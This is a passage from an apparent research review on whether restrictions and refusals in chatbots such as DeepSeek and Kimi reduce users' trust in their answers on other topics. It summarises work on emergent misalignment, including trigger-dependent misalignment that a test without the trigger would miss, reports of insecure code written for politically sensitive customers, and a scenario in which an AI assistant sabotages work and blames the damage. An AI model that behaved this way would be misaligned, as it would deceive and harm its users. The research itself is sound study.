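The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Each variation produced 250 programs, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the starting rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations, so the worst results will be partly due to luck, and it doesn't explain how it allowed for this. It also has security products to sell. But bad luck would be no more likely on topics that Beijing considers sensitive, and CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller version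 of R1.

The cause is less certain than the effect. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate their names with something negative, which then affected its code. But there was no copy of R1 without that training to compare it with. The hypothetical customers in CrowdStrike's test also included the Islamic State. If code for the Islamic State was just as insecure, R1 might write worse code for controversial customers in general, and the cause might not be Chinese politics. The published results do not give a figure for that code.

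For most users, the starting rate is probably the more useful number. CrowdStrike judged R1 a very capable coding model when requests contained no sensitive words, and in many cases comparable to the leading models of its time. The study gives a shopkeeper in Lyon who wants a website no reason to trust the code less because R1 refuses to discuss Tiananmen, but it does give a Tibetan charity good reason to, and the charity couldn't see the problem by looking at the finished site.

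Broader tests also show no collapse in general ability. The US standards agency NIST included Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a comparison of seven models. It measured how closely their answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's line and tested their abilities separately. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, all seven scored between 85.5 and 90.2 per cent. The gaps were much wider in mathematics and hacking. These scores cannot isolate the effect of a restriction, because the models differ in size, age and training, but they suggest that political restrictions need not come with a large loss of general knowledge.

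### Removing a skill on purpose

A recent release allows a rare comparison of a model with and without a restriction. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company planned to publish the weights, which it could not recall once others had downloaded them.

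Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of the model's training and kept general programming tasks. This restriction is open, because Moonshot announced it, but unlike a refusal it is meant to make the model less able to do the restricted tasks. Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently discovered flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

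The restriction had a modest effect even on its target. Maier explains that the model's hacking ability was a by-product of general training, and that Moonshot had not tried to teach it. That makes the ability hard to remove cleanly. Removing security material could also weaken related skills, such as spotting flaws in one's own code.

The release does not settle whether that happened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) reports gains over K3 in every domain, but K3.1 Pro also had far more training than K3, which could hide a loss. Answering the question would require comparing the versions with and without the cuts on ordinary programming, and Maier describes that comparison only for writing attacks. The scores do show that a developer can restrict one skill and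 still release a model that is excellent at closely related work, so it would be wrong to conclude from the cuts that Kimi must be poor at programming.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Other experiments show that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and found disturbing behaviour unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence for making quick money, and others said that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

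The size of the effect depends on the questions. After the training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the figure was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

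Training a model on harmful material about one topic can also make it less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3's score on MASK, a separate test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent after training on risky financial material. A user who discovered that a company had trained its model to give reckless financial advice would be right to doubt its other answers.

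Not all narrow training causes broad misalignment. The original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, includes a version of the experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was still insecure, but the broad misalignment did not appear. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets that cause the effect. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained copies on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these copies showed almost no broad misalignment. The spread therefore seems to depend on what the model learns to do, not just on how narrow the training is.

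One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Examples from someone who secretly sabotages customers' code may lead the model to take on a generally malicious character, while examples from a teacher give it no reason to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives this idea some support. Blocking a set of internal patterns linked to such a character during training prevented the broad effect, and adding the patterns to an untouched model produced it. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation still contested.

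If the explanation is right, political restrictions should differ in how much they affect answers on other topics. Teaching a model to say "I can't discuss that" is fairly close to training it on the harmless answers in the control experiments. A model that learns to present a Nobel laureate as a weapons scientist is learning to deceive users, which is closer to the insecure code. But this is an inference from other kinds of training, since none of these experiments taught a model to censor politics and then tested its medical advice.

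The 2025 paper also has a result that resembles CrowdStrike's. When researchers trained models to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, the models became broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Emergent misalignment might explain why R1's code got worse at the mention of Tibet, as CrowdStrike proposes. But Betley and colleagues saw hostile answers, while the extra flaws in R1's code could also come from something like carelessness.

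### Which restrictions stay local

Filters in the service around a model are the restrictions most likely to affect only their intended topic, though they can block a related question by mistake, as may have happened with a question about the Great Wall. Refusals that come from training also seem to be mostly confined to the restricted topic. DeepSeek and Kimi remained strong at programming, and in the DeepSeek audit the model did not refuse any questions on the comparison or science topics.

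Hidden slants spread further, mainly to related subjects. DeepSeek's answers diverged from its reasoning when questions concerned public health and the environment, where censored news overlaps with ordinary questions. In CrowdStrike's test, adding a politically sensitive name to a programming request was enough to cause the problem there too. Users would do better to check whether their question touches the restricted subject than whether it belongs to a different field.

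Training a model to deceive or harm its users is the intervention most likely to affect its answers on other topics. Users who know that a developer trained a model this way may have reason to trust all its answers less, but they can't learn this from a refusal alone. The wider effect of removing training material is less clear, because the Kimi figures measure only the skill that Moonshot wanted to reduce.

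These numbers are also a reason to expect most carry-over to be small. In the earlier worked example, a refusal lowered expected reliability in other domains by seven points, assuming that broad interference would reduce reliability by 30. If interference reduced it by only the eight points that CrowdStrike measured in the Tibet case, the same refusal should lower expected reliability by less than two. That drop matters far less to the transplant patient than the ordinary risk that a chatbot gets a dose wrong. The eight-point figure is also for programming, and none of these audits measured whether politically restricted models give worse medical advice.

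## Experiments on models that refuse some questions

The audits suggest that a refusal should usually lower a user's trust in a model's other answers only slightly. Most experiments on refusals cannot show whether users react that way, because they measure only how people feel about the refusal itself. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) also asked people how accurate they found the answers the system did give.

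### A chatbot that refuses two or four times in eighteen

In February 2026 the researchers recruited 599 adults in the United States, nearly three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant read 18 questions and a chatbot's replies, which appeared as if someone were typing them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a standard test set, and covered subjects such as health, law, finance and physics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question in advance, and the researchers had checked both.

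One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. Two groups saw two refusals and 16 answers, and another two saw four refusals and 14 answers, with the answers again split equally between correct and false. The basic refusal was "I am unable to answer that question." One of the two groups at each refusal frequency also saw a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

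After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. If the reply answered the question, they also rated its accuracy. At the end, they rated the whole system on 13 items, including how competent, reliable and trustworthy it seemed and whether they intended to use it. The researchers averaged these 13 ratings into one overall score.

| Refusals seen | Accuracy of correct answers | Accuracy of false answers | Satisfaction with refusals | Overall score |
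|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.06 | – | 3.35 |
| Two, no reason | 3.86 | 3.06 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Two, with reason | 3.89 | 3.05 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| Four, no reason | 3.92 | 3.11 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| Four, with reason | 3.91 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

(The overall scores are estimates for a participant with an average need for closure, a trait explained below.)

Participants could tell correct answers from false ones to some extent. Their accuracy ratings hardly differed between the groups, and refusals had no significant effect on them (F(4,594) = 0.42, p = .791). The overall score did not differ significantly either (p = .698).

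Participants rated their satisfaction at about 3.8 for correct answers, about 3.0 for false answers and only 1.2 for unexplained refusals. They preferred an answer they considered less accurate to no answer, which is a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when there were two, but made no significant difference when there were four.

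People can therefore strongly dislike a refusal and still rate the answers around it as they otherwise would. In the rest of the research, too, a low rating for a refusal is poor evidence that the user has lost trust in the model's other answers.

### Careful or incapable

Nahar and colleagues considered two conclusions that users might draw from a refusal. Users might conclude that the system is careful and answers only when it is fairly sure, so its other answers deserve more trust, as in the earlier example of a model that abstains on an obscure drug interaction. Or they might conclude that the system is incapable, so its other answers deserve less trust. Four refusals should suggest incapability more strongly than two.

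The results support neither. Participants rated correct answers from the refusing systems as slightly less accurate than those from the system that never refused, and false answers as slightly more accurate on average, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also estimated how confident the AI was in each reply, from 0 to 100 per cent. Their estimates were about 46 points lower for refusals than for answers, so they took a refusal as a sign of uncertainty about that question. But they did not rate a system that sometimes refused as significantly more confident in its answers than one that never refused.

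An unchanged average could hide opposite reactions in different people, and the overall scores show some sign of this. The researchers measured participants' need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People one standard deviation above average on this trait scored the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the refusing ones (p = .003). People one standard deviation below average scored it 0.24 points lower, but that difference was not significant (p = .087). The accuracy ratings showed no significant split of this kind. Need for closure seems to have more effect on how much people like a refusing system than on whether they believe its answers.

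Refusals had no measurable effect on how accurate participants found the system's answers, but participants in the same experiment were a little more suspicious when asked about refusals in general. They averaged 3.25 out of 5 when asked whether they question an AI system's reliability when it refuses to answer. Someone who relied on that survey question alone might expect refusals to reduce trust somewhat.

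One likely reason is that participants could judge many answers by their content. A person who already knows something about a health myth or a point of law does not need to guess from the chatbot's behavior whether its answer is right. The transplant patient asking about her dose was less able to judge the answer herself, and people like her may rely more on what they know about the source. The experiment did not compare answers that people could judge for themselves with answers they could not.

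Ignoring the refusals also happened to be correct. In every group, half of the answers were false, and the researchers rotated the refusals across questions, so a refusal was unrelated to the reliability of the other answers. Participants could not have known this, because the researchers told them about the deliberate errors only afterwards. If a model's refusals did predict errors elsewhere, as they roughly did among Chinese models answering questions about Chinese politics, users who ignored them would miss a useful warning.

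### What the result leaves open

The refusals in this experiment were what this report calls abstentions. They either gave no reason or cited a lack of good information, so they might have made participants doubt the system's competence but gave them little reason to suspect dishonesty or bias. The researchers also left out polarizing subjects such as politics and religion, where a user might suspect that somebody wanted the model to stay silent.

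The refusals were also scattered across subjects. Someone who saw a chatbot decline one question about biology and another about finance could not conclude that it avoids a particular topic. The experiment therefore tested whether people trust a system's answers less when it sometimes declines to give one, but it could not test whether distrust spreads from a restricted domain to others.

The random order of the replies is also a problem because participants rated some answers before seeing any refusal, which dilutes any effect the refusals had. With two refusals placed at random among 18 replies, on average a third of the answers come before the first refusal, and with four refusals, a fifth do. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that the random order prevented them from examining how a refusal affects the ratings of later answers.

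The published figures show roughly how large an effect the experiment could have missed. On average, correct answers scored 0.08 points lower when the system sometimes refused, with a 95 per cent range from about 0.06 points higher to 0.23 points lower. If a rating of 1 means 0 per cent reliable and a rating of 5 means 100 per cent, the fall of seven percentage points in the worked example would equal 0.28 on this scale. The early answers would dilute it to about 0.2, which is inside the range. A fall of two percentage points, closer to what the audits would justify, would be far too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment rules out a collapse of trust after a few refusals, but not the modest carry-over that a rational user might show.

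Real chatbots also tend to give different reasons for refusing harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The models sometimes gave no reason, and otherwise said they lacked the ability, cited the developer's rules or objected that the request was wrong. Most models mainly objected to the request, which shifts responsibility onto the user. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given may affect whether people come to distrust the model, but they did not test this on users.

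By contrast, DeepSeek's message, "beyond my current scope", is close to the wording that Nahar and colleagues used. A user who saw this message without knowing the cause might well react as their participants did and keep judging each answer by its content. Someone who had read about the censorship would understand it differently, and the experiment provides no evidence about such users.

### Systems that are known to abstain

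In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) had already found that declining to answer did not seem to damage trust in a simpler system. They asked 108 people in the UK to decide whether each of 30 phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from software. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For those ten, the software gave one group the correct label, a second group the wrong label and a third group no label. The researchers told the third group that the software sometimes could not reach a decision.

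Participants then rated the software's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.72 for the version that abstained, 5.78 for the version that was always right, and 5.88 for the version that was wrong on the ambiguous phrases. Neither these differences nor those in ratings of competence were significant.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Software that was wrong a third of the time earned as much trust as software that was always right, so the ratings were too insensitive to detect even a large difference in reliability. Many participants evidently did not notice the errors. On the ambiguous phrases, people who saw wrong suggestions chose the right label only 42 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for people who saw no suggestion. Yet 56 per cent of those who saw wrong suggestions said that the software had not influenced them. Papenmeier and colleagues asked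 about the software as a whole, so their ratings do not measure how much people trusted the labels it did provide.

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026), a field study, found a more favourable response to abstention. AVA is an assistant that draws its answers from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports do not support an answer, it replies that it does not know, explains why and suggests another way to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used AVA over five months, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them. Users took the explained abstentions as a sign of what the system covered and that it was trustworthy.

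This resembles the "careful system" conclusion that participants in the American experiment did not draw. AVA's users had more information than those participants. They knew which library the assistant used, and its answers linked to the supporting pages, so they could check whether it was as careful as it appeared. Perhaps people need to understand the rule behind a refusal before they conclude anything about the other answers. If so, a restriction that users know about could affect trust more than an unexplained refusal, and could raise or lower it depending on the rule.

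The AVA study cannot settle this, however. Karnatak and colleagues did not compare AVA with a version that never abstains, and they report that the links and the World Bank's reputation also shaped users' trust. Several of the researchers work for the World Bank. Twenty interviews can show that some users reason this way, but not how common that reasoning is or how much the abstentions added to users' trust.

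### The wording and the reason

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) tested four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy limits. Participants found brief refusals that gave no reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 480 people each rated eight replies. Participants received a request and a motive for making it, such as asking for classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to turn them into something offensive. The chatbot then answered fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered a related topic or gave a deliberately vague reply. People preferred full answers whatever their supposed motive. Of the other replies, they liked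 the vague one best, and it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

Zheng and colleagues call this vague reply partial compliance, which they define as appearing cooperative while leaving out specific information and not disclosing the refusal. It is therefore a hidden restriction. A developer who chose refusals by how much users like them would move from open restrictions towards hidden ones.

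People also seem to care about the reason for a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36 per cent of their comparisons, refusals that cited a technical limit won 16 per cent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent.

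The worse results for ethical refusals are more naturally explained by irritation at being judged than by distrust of the model's abilities, since it is technical refusals that indicate the model cannot do something. Pasch suggests that people may find ethical refusals moralizing. The prompts may also explain part of the gap, since the two kinds of refusal usually follow different requests. Ethical refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive, for instance when it involved illegal content, which suggests that users make some allowance for a restriction they consider justified.

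None of these three studies measured trust in other answers. Wester and colleagues asked about the refusal itself, and the Chatbot Arena votes cover a single exchange with no later answer to judge. Zheng and colleagues came slightly closer by asking whether people would use the chatbot again, but a person may avoid a chatbot because it is unhelpful and still believe what it says.

The study's design could be adapted to test whether a restricted reply changes trust in a chatbot's other answers. Each participant used four chatbots and received one full answer and one restricted reply from each, in random order. Asking participants how accurate they thought each full answer was would show whether they believed it less when it followed the restricted reply. Both requests to each chatbot concerned the same kind of safety problem, so researchers would also have to put the second request in another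 domain.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real conversations to study whether people keep chatting after a refusal. A chatbot's replies vary partly by chance, so the same model may refuse one person's request and grant an almost identical one from someone else. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment. In two public collections of chat logs covering 15 models, he compared how often people sent another message after a refusal with how often they did so after an answer to a similar request. He included only requests that an automatic filter had rated as at least slightly risky.

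Kireyev tested four of the models on two separate samples of conversations, bringing the total to 19 estimates, of which 13 were reasonably precise. In seven of these, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, while the other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. These estimates are valid only if the matched requests did not differ in some hidden way that affected both the model's reply and the user's next step. For example, a user who tries to trick the model into answering might be unusually determined.

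Sending another message is an ambiguous sign of trust. For GPT-3.5 in one sample, refusals were estimated to make people more likely to continue, though the result was compatible with no effect. Kireyev attributes the estimate to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. Other people may leave because they have taken the question to a search engine, while still trusting the chatbot on everything else. What people ask next would be better evidence of whether a refusal affects trust on other topics. If users whose political questions the model refused went on to ask it fewer medical questions than similar users who got an answer, that would at least show a change in reliance across domains.

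### The missing experiment

No known experiment has told people that a model is restricted on one topic and then measured their trust in its answers on another. Nahar and colleagues came closest. They measured how accurate people found the remaining answers, but their participants never learned of a restricted topic. A later section describes experiments that come closer on this point by warning people about a source's political bias.

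Researchers could test the effect of a known restriction directly by telling a random third of participants, before the first question, that the chatbot does not give truthful answers about Chinese politics. Another third would read a criticism unrelated to honesty, such as a complaint about slow replies, to separate the effect of the restriction from that of bad news in general. The rest would read nothing. Everyone would then see the same answers about medicine and programming, including some they could not easily judge for themselves. The researchers should record both how participants rate the answers and whether they check them, because trust and use did not match in the smart-home experiment.

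The experiment would need to be large enough to detect a small effect. If accuracy ratings varied between people as much as they did in Nahar and colleagues' study, about 100 participants per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a seven-point fall in trust. Detecting a two-point fall with the same probability would take about 1,250 per group.

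## Experiments on trust carried from one task or device to another

The refusal experiments could not test whether distrust spreads between domains. Other researchers have let people discover that a system does badly at one task, or that one of its parts is faulty, and then measured their trust in its other tasks or parts. But in nearly all of these experiments, the system makes mistakes and has not been told to avoid a subject. The results show how readily people generalise from errors, and people may respond differently to a restriction.

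### One assistant, three tasks

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues most closely resembled everyday use of a chatbot. They asked 240 American adults to work with one simulated assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Each task had ten items, and the researchers varied the order so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

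Before each task, participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next item right. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate.

Participants partly carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next (coefficient 0.296, standard error 0.043). In a simpler model that pooled all the observations, the difference was about 4 points (coefficient 0.432). Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

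A hypothetical example shows how these two results combine. Suppose a participant starts with grammar and expects the assistant to be right 70 per cent of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get seven of ten answers right. The assistant then gets three of ten grammar items right. Combined with her starting belief, that makes 10 correct answers out of 20, so under Bayes' rule her estimate should fall to 50 per cent. If she moves only half as far, she ends at 60. Had she started with the picture questions and seen nine of ten answers correct, her estimate should have risen to 80, and moving half as far would have left her at 75. The gap between 60 and 75 is 15 points, and 0.296 of that is about 4.4, so her first estimate for the travel task would be about 4.4 points lower after the bad experience than after the good one.

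Biswas and colleagues also estimated the same quantity more directly, using the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task as the predictor. Each extra point of accuracy raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points, so an assistant that was 90 per cent accurate raised it about five points more than one that was 30 per cent accurate. This estimate is the better evidence that experience caused the change, because the researchers decided at random which task came first.

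The coefficient of 0.296 is harder to interpret because some people are more optimistic about AI and give high estimates throughout. A participant who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with an estimate about eight points higher. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the coefficient fell to 0.041 and was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison uses only two observations per person, and it tends to underestimate carry-over because someone who happens to start the second task with a high estimate will probably also end it with one, which makes their start in the third task look low by comparison.

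The assistant was also always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so the five-point difference could partly reflect what people conclude from grammar failures specifically, rather than from low accuracy in general.

### Was the carry-over a mistake?

Biswas and colleagues count any positive coefficient as a bias, but some carry-over is rational because one assistant performed all three tasks. Someone who thought that 30 per cent of their uncertainty about each task came from uncertainty about the assistant as a whole would, by Bayes' rule, show a coefficient of 0.3. The experiment cannot show whether 30 per cent is too much, because the researchers chose the accuracy levels.

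There is some evidence that people overestimate how much an AI's abilities have in common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence against it. If so, slow updating may partly protect them from this error. The invented participant learned only half of what she should have from the grammar task, so she had less distrust to carry into the next task. If she had followed Bayes' rule within each task and kept the same coefficient, the two starting beliefs would have differed by nine points.

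A five-point difference in belief would hardly change what people do. In the statistical model Biswas and colleagues fitted to participants' choices, it corresponds to a fall from 50 per cent to just under 48 in the chance of letting the assistant answer. A few rounds of feedback would also reduce the difference, because participants saw the correct answer every time. Users of a real chatbot often don't find out whether it was right, so their first impression may last longer.

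### What people infer from a single answer

Carry-over seems to be weaker still when people have seen only one answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most pairs did not change people's estimates.

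This result is compatible with the three-task experiment, despite the apparent conflict. If the invented participant had seen one wrong answer instead of ten answers, Bayes' rule would have lowered her estimate for grammar by about six points. She would have lowered it by about three and carried one point over to the next task. Many people would report a change that small as no change.

Vafa and colleagues trained a program to find the pairs that did change beliefs, and it predicted them fairly well from the wording of the questions. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern, in which some questions seem much more relevant to each other than others. A user who sees a chatbot avoid a question about the Chinese government may then change their view of its answers on Chinese history but not on medicine. However, the participants judged an unnamed, hypothetical model only by whether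 it was right, and they had no developer or government to be suspicious of.

Trust also depends on which questions a model fails. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper which found that people infer too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. They assume that anything that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, which is often false of AI. Most educated adults outside China could say roughly what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, so someone who mistakes a chatbot's evasive answer for ignorance might conclude that it knows very little. Someone who knows about the censorship has no reason to conclude this.

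### Machines with several parts

Researchers have studied a similar problem in industrial and aviation equipment since the early 1990s. They ask whether operators who find one faulty part lose trust in only that part (component-specific trust) or in the whole machine (system-wide trust).

The first results favoured component-specific trust. Lopez and colleagues recount that John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed to carry out an action. People's trust in that subsystem could change without their trust in the other two changing.

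Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to carry out a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids were not equally reliable. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately.

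With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half the system, which may have led participants to blame the whole. Researchers then tested more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four, with aids that were either 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Telling participants about the aids and giving them feedback improved their performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid still showed a largely system-wide pattern. The pattern appeared again in a later experiment with eight gauges and one unreliable aid, where false alarms damaged trust in the other aids more than missed faults did. The parallel with chatbots is loose, but an unnecessary refusal, like a false alarm, is a fault the user sees at once, while an omission is easy to overlook.

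When trust is system-wide, the faulty part usually loses the most trust and the reliable parts lose less, which Lopez and colleagues call a "pull down". This effect is hard to prevent. In one study, feedback on every component helped people tell the components apart, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the others. In another, researchers gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but this did not prevent the effect either.

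People may also react this way to a fault they have only heard about. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. In one version of the story, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation behind them had failed. Those who read this version reported less trust in the masks and in other equipment, such as the autopilot, the landing gear and the seat's video screen. In a second experiment, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, and this lowered their trust in devices such as the cruise control and the brakes.

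This design resembles the case of a user who has read that DeepSeek is censored but has never seen it happen. Such reactions are difficult to call irrational. A passenger can reasonably suspect a common cause because the equipment on one plane shares a maintenance crew, although Rice and colleagues call the devices unrelated. Similarly, a rental company that ignores a broken fuel light may have ignored the brakes too. But the only trait that predicted the loss of trust in the working devices was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails. It explained about a fifth of the variation in both experiments, so some of the loss may be annoyance rather than inference.

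It is not clear why the early experiments had different results. Lopez and colleagues point out that the few studies to find component-specific trust include the only three that ran over several days. Most of the others lasted less than an hour and often put participants under time pressure or gave them a second task. Someone who is busy and new to a machine may have to judge it as a whole. If that is the reason, a person who has used a chatbot at leisure for months, like the transplant patient in eastern China, should be better at judging it separately on each subject than a person who first tried it last week.

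### One voice or four

The gauges and drones were visibly separate, but a chatbot answers questions about politics and medicine in the same window and style, which might make it harder to think of its abilities as separate. Lopez and colleagues tested something similar in a smart-home experiment by changing how many voices the system used.

The participants, all university students, could set the lights in each of four rooms by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a separate assistant in each room, each with its own name and voice. After 12 faultless rounds, the living-room control dropped to 60 per cent reliability for the next 48 rounds, while the controls in the other three rooms stayed at 100 per cent. Participants rated their trust in each room's control from 0 to 100 after each stage. The table shows the average ratings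 before and after the fault appeared.

| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the faulty room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of automation in the faulty room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use of automation in the other three rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the faulty room, and the small declines for the other rooms were not significant. With one voice, trust changed for every room, but for the three reliable rooms it rose by almost 20 points. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room came with changes in trust for the others. But a rise is the opposite of the "pull down" effect, so the result does not show that a single voice makes distrust spread.

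Trust may have risen with experience because it started oddly low, at about 46 out of 100 for controls that had never failed. But people with four voices had just as much experience of the reliable rooms, and their trust did not rise. The reliable rooms may also have looked better next to an unreliable one. Lopez and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an unreliable machine made its reliable partner seem more trustworthy.

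Another explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that admitting failure made the assistant more believable. After each failure, it announced that it had not been able to adjust the living-room lights correctly. This gives people a reason to believe the same assistant when it reports success in other rooms, but no reason to believe the three other assistants when each room has its own. If so, a chatbot that openly says what it cannot do might gain trust on other subjects, as the World Bank's assistant seems to have done with some of its users, while one that hides its restrictions would not.

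Participants in both groups used the faulty control less, and on average they used the reliable ones more. This increase seems to have come from the single-voice group, whose average use of the reliable controls rose along with their trust. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = .295), and with 41 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

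### From one AI system to others

Some people who distrust one system extend that distrust to separate ones. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes an experiment on whether watching one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it did, and describe the effect as a spillover. The abstract of *One Bad Apple* gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

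Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared reactions to mistakes by government algorithms and by people. One group read a news story about an algorithm in Arkansas that cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Another group read the same story with a human official instead. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or official doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. They gave the Kentucky algorithm 5.3 and the Kentucky official 4.8. A sample of people with a background in computing or high technology showed a similar gap.

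Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that all algorithms are much alike. In one study they told participants that states hired different contractors, so their algorithms had little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.3 to 4.6, close to the rating for the official. Giving a person the final say over the second algorithm's calculations also removed the gap.

These results fit the common-cause condition fairly well. People thought the second algorithm less likely to make mistakes when they learned that it had little in common with the first. Chatbot users might likewise trust a medical answer more if they learned that a political answer had been deleted by a separate filter that played no part in the medical one. However, both algorithms in these studies did the same job, so participants never had to generalise from one domain to another. The main comparisons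 also lack a group that read about no failure, so they show that people generalise more from algorithms than from officials, but not how much the story reduced trust in the second algorithm.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of mistakes. Some participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that intentionally downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its late work. Others read about one that installed ordinary software. In the second of two experiments, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal. Participants rated how likely Ezal was to behave immorally, from 1 to 7, and also rated AIs in general and humans in general.

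When Ezal was an AI, its bad behaviour raised its own rating from 2.4 to 5.2 and the rating for all AIs from 2.5 to 3.6, an increase about 40 per cent as large. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans in general barely changed. In the first experiment, which compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, the individual's behaviour affected the two groups to a similar extent. The supposed double standard therefore appeared only when people judged humanity as a whole, about which they presumably already had firm views.

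This is the only one of these experiments in which a machine misbehaves on purpose, which makes it relevant to users who think a chatbot is deceiving them. But Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements, not trust in answers. A person could think AIs are inclined to cheat and still accept what one says about a common painkiller.

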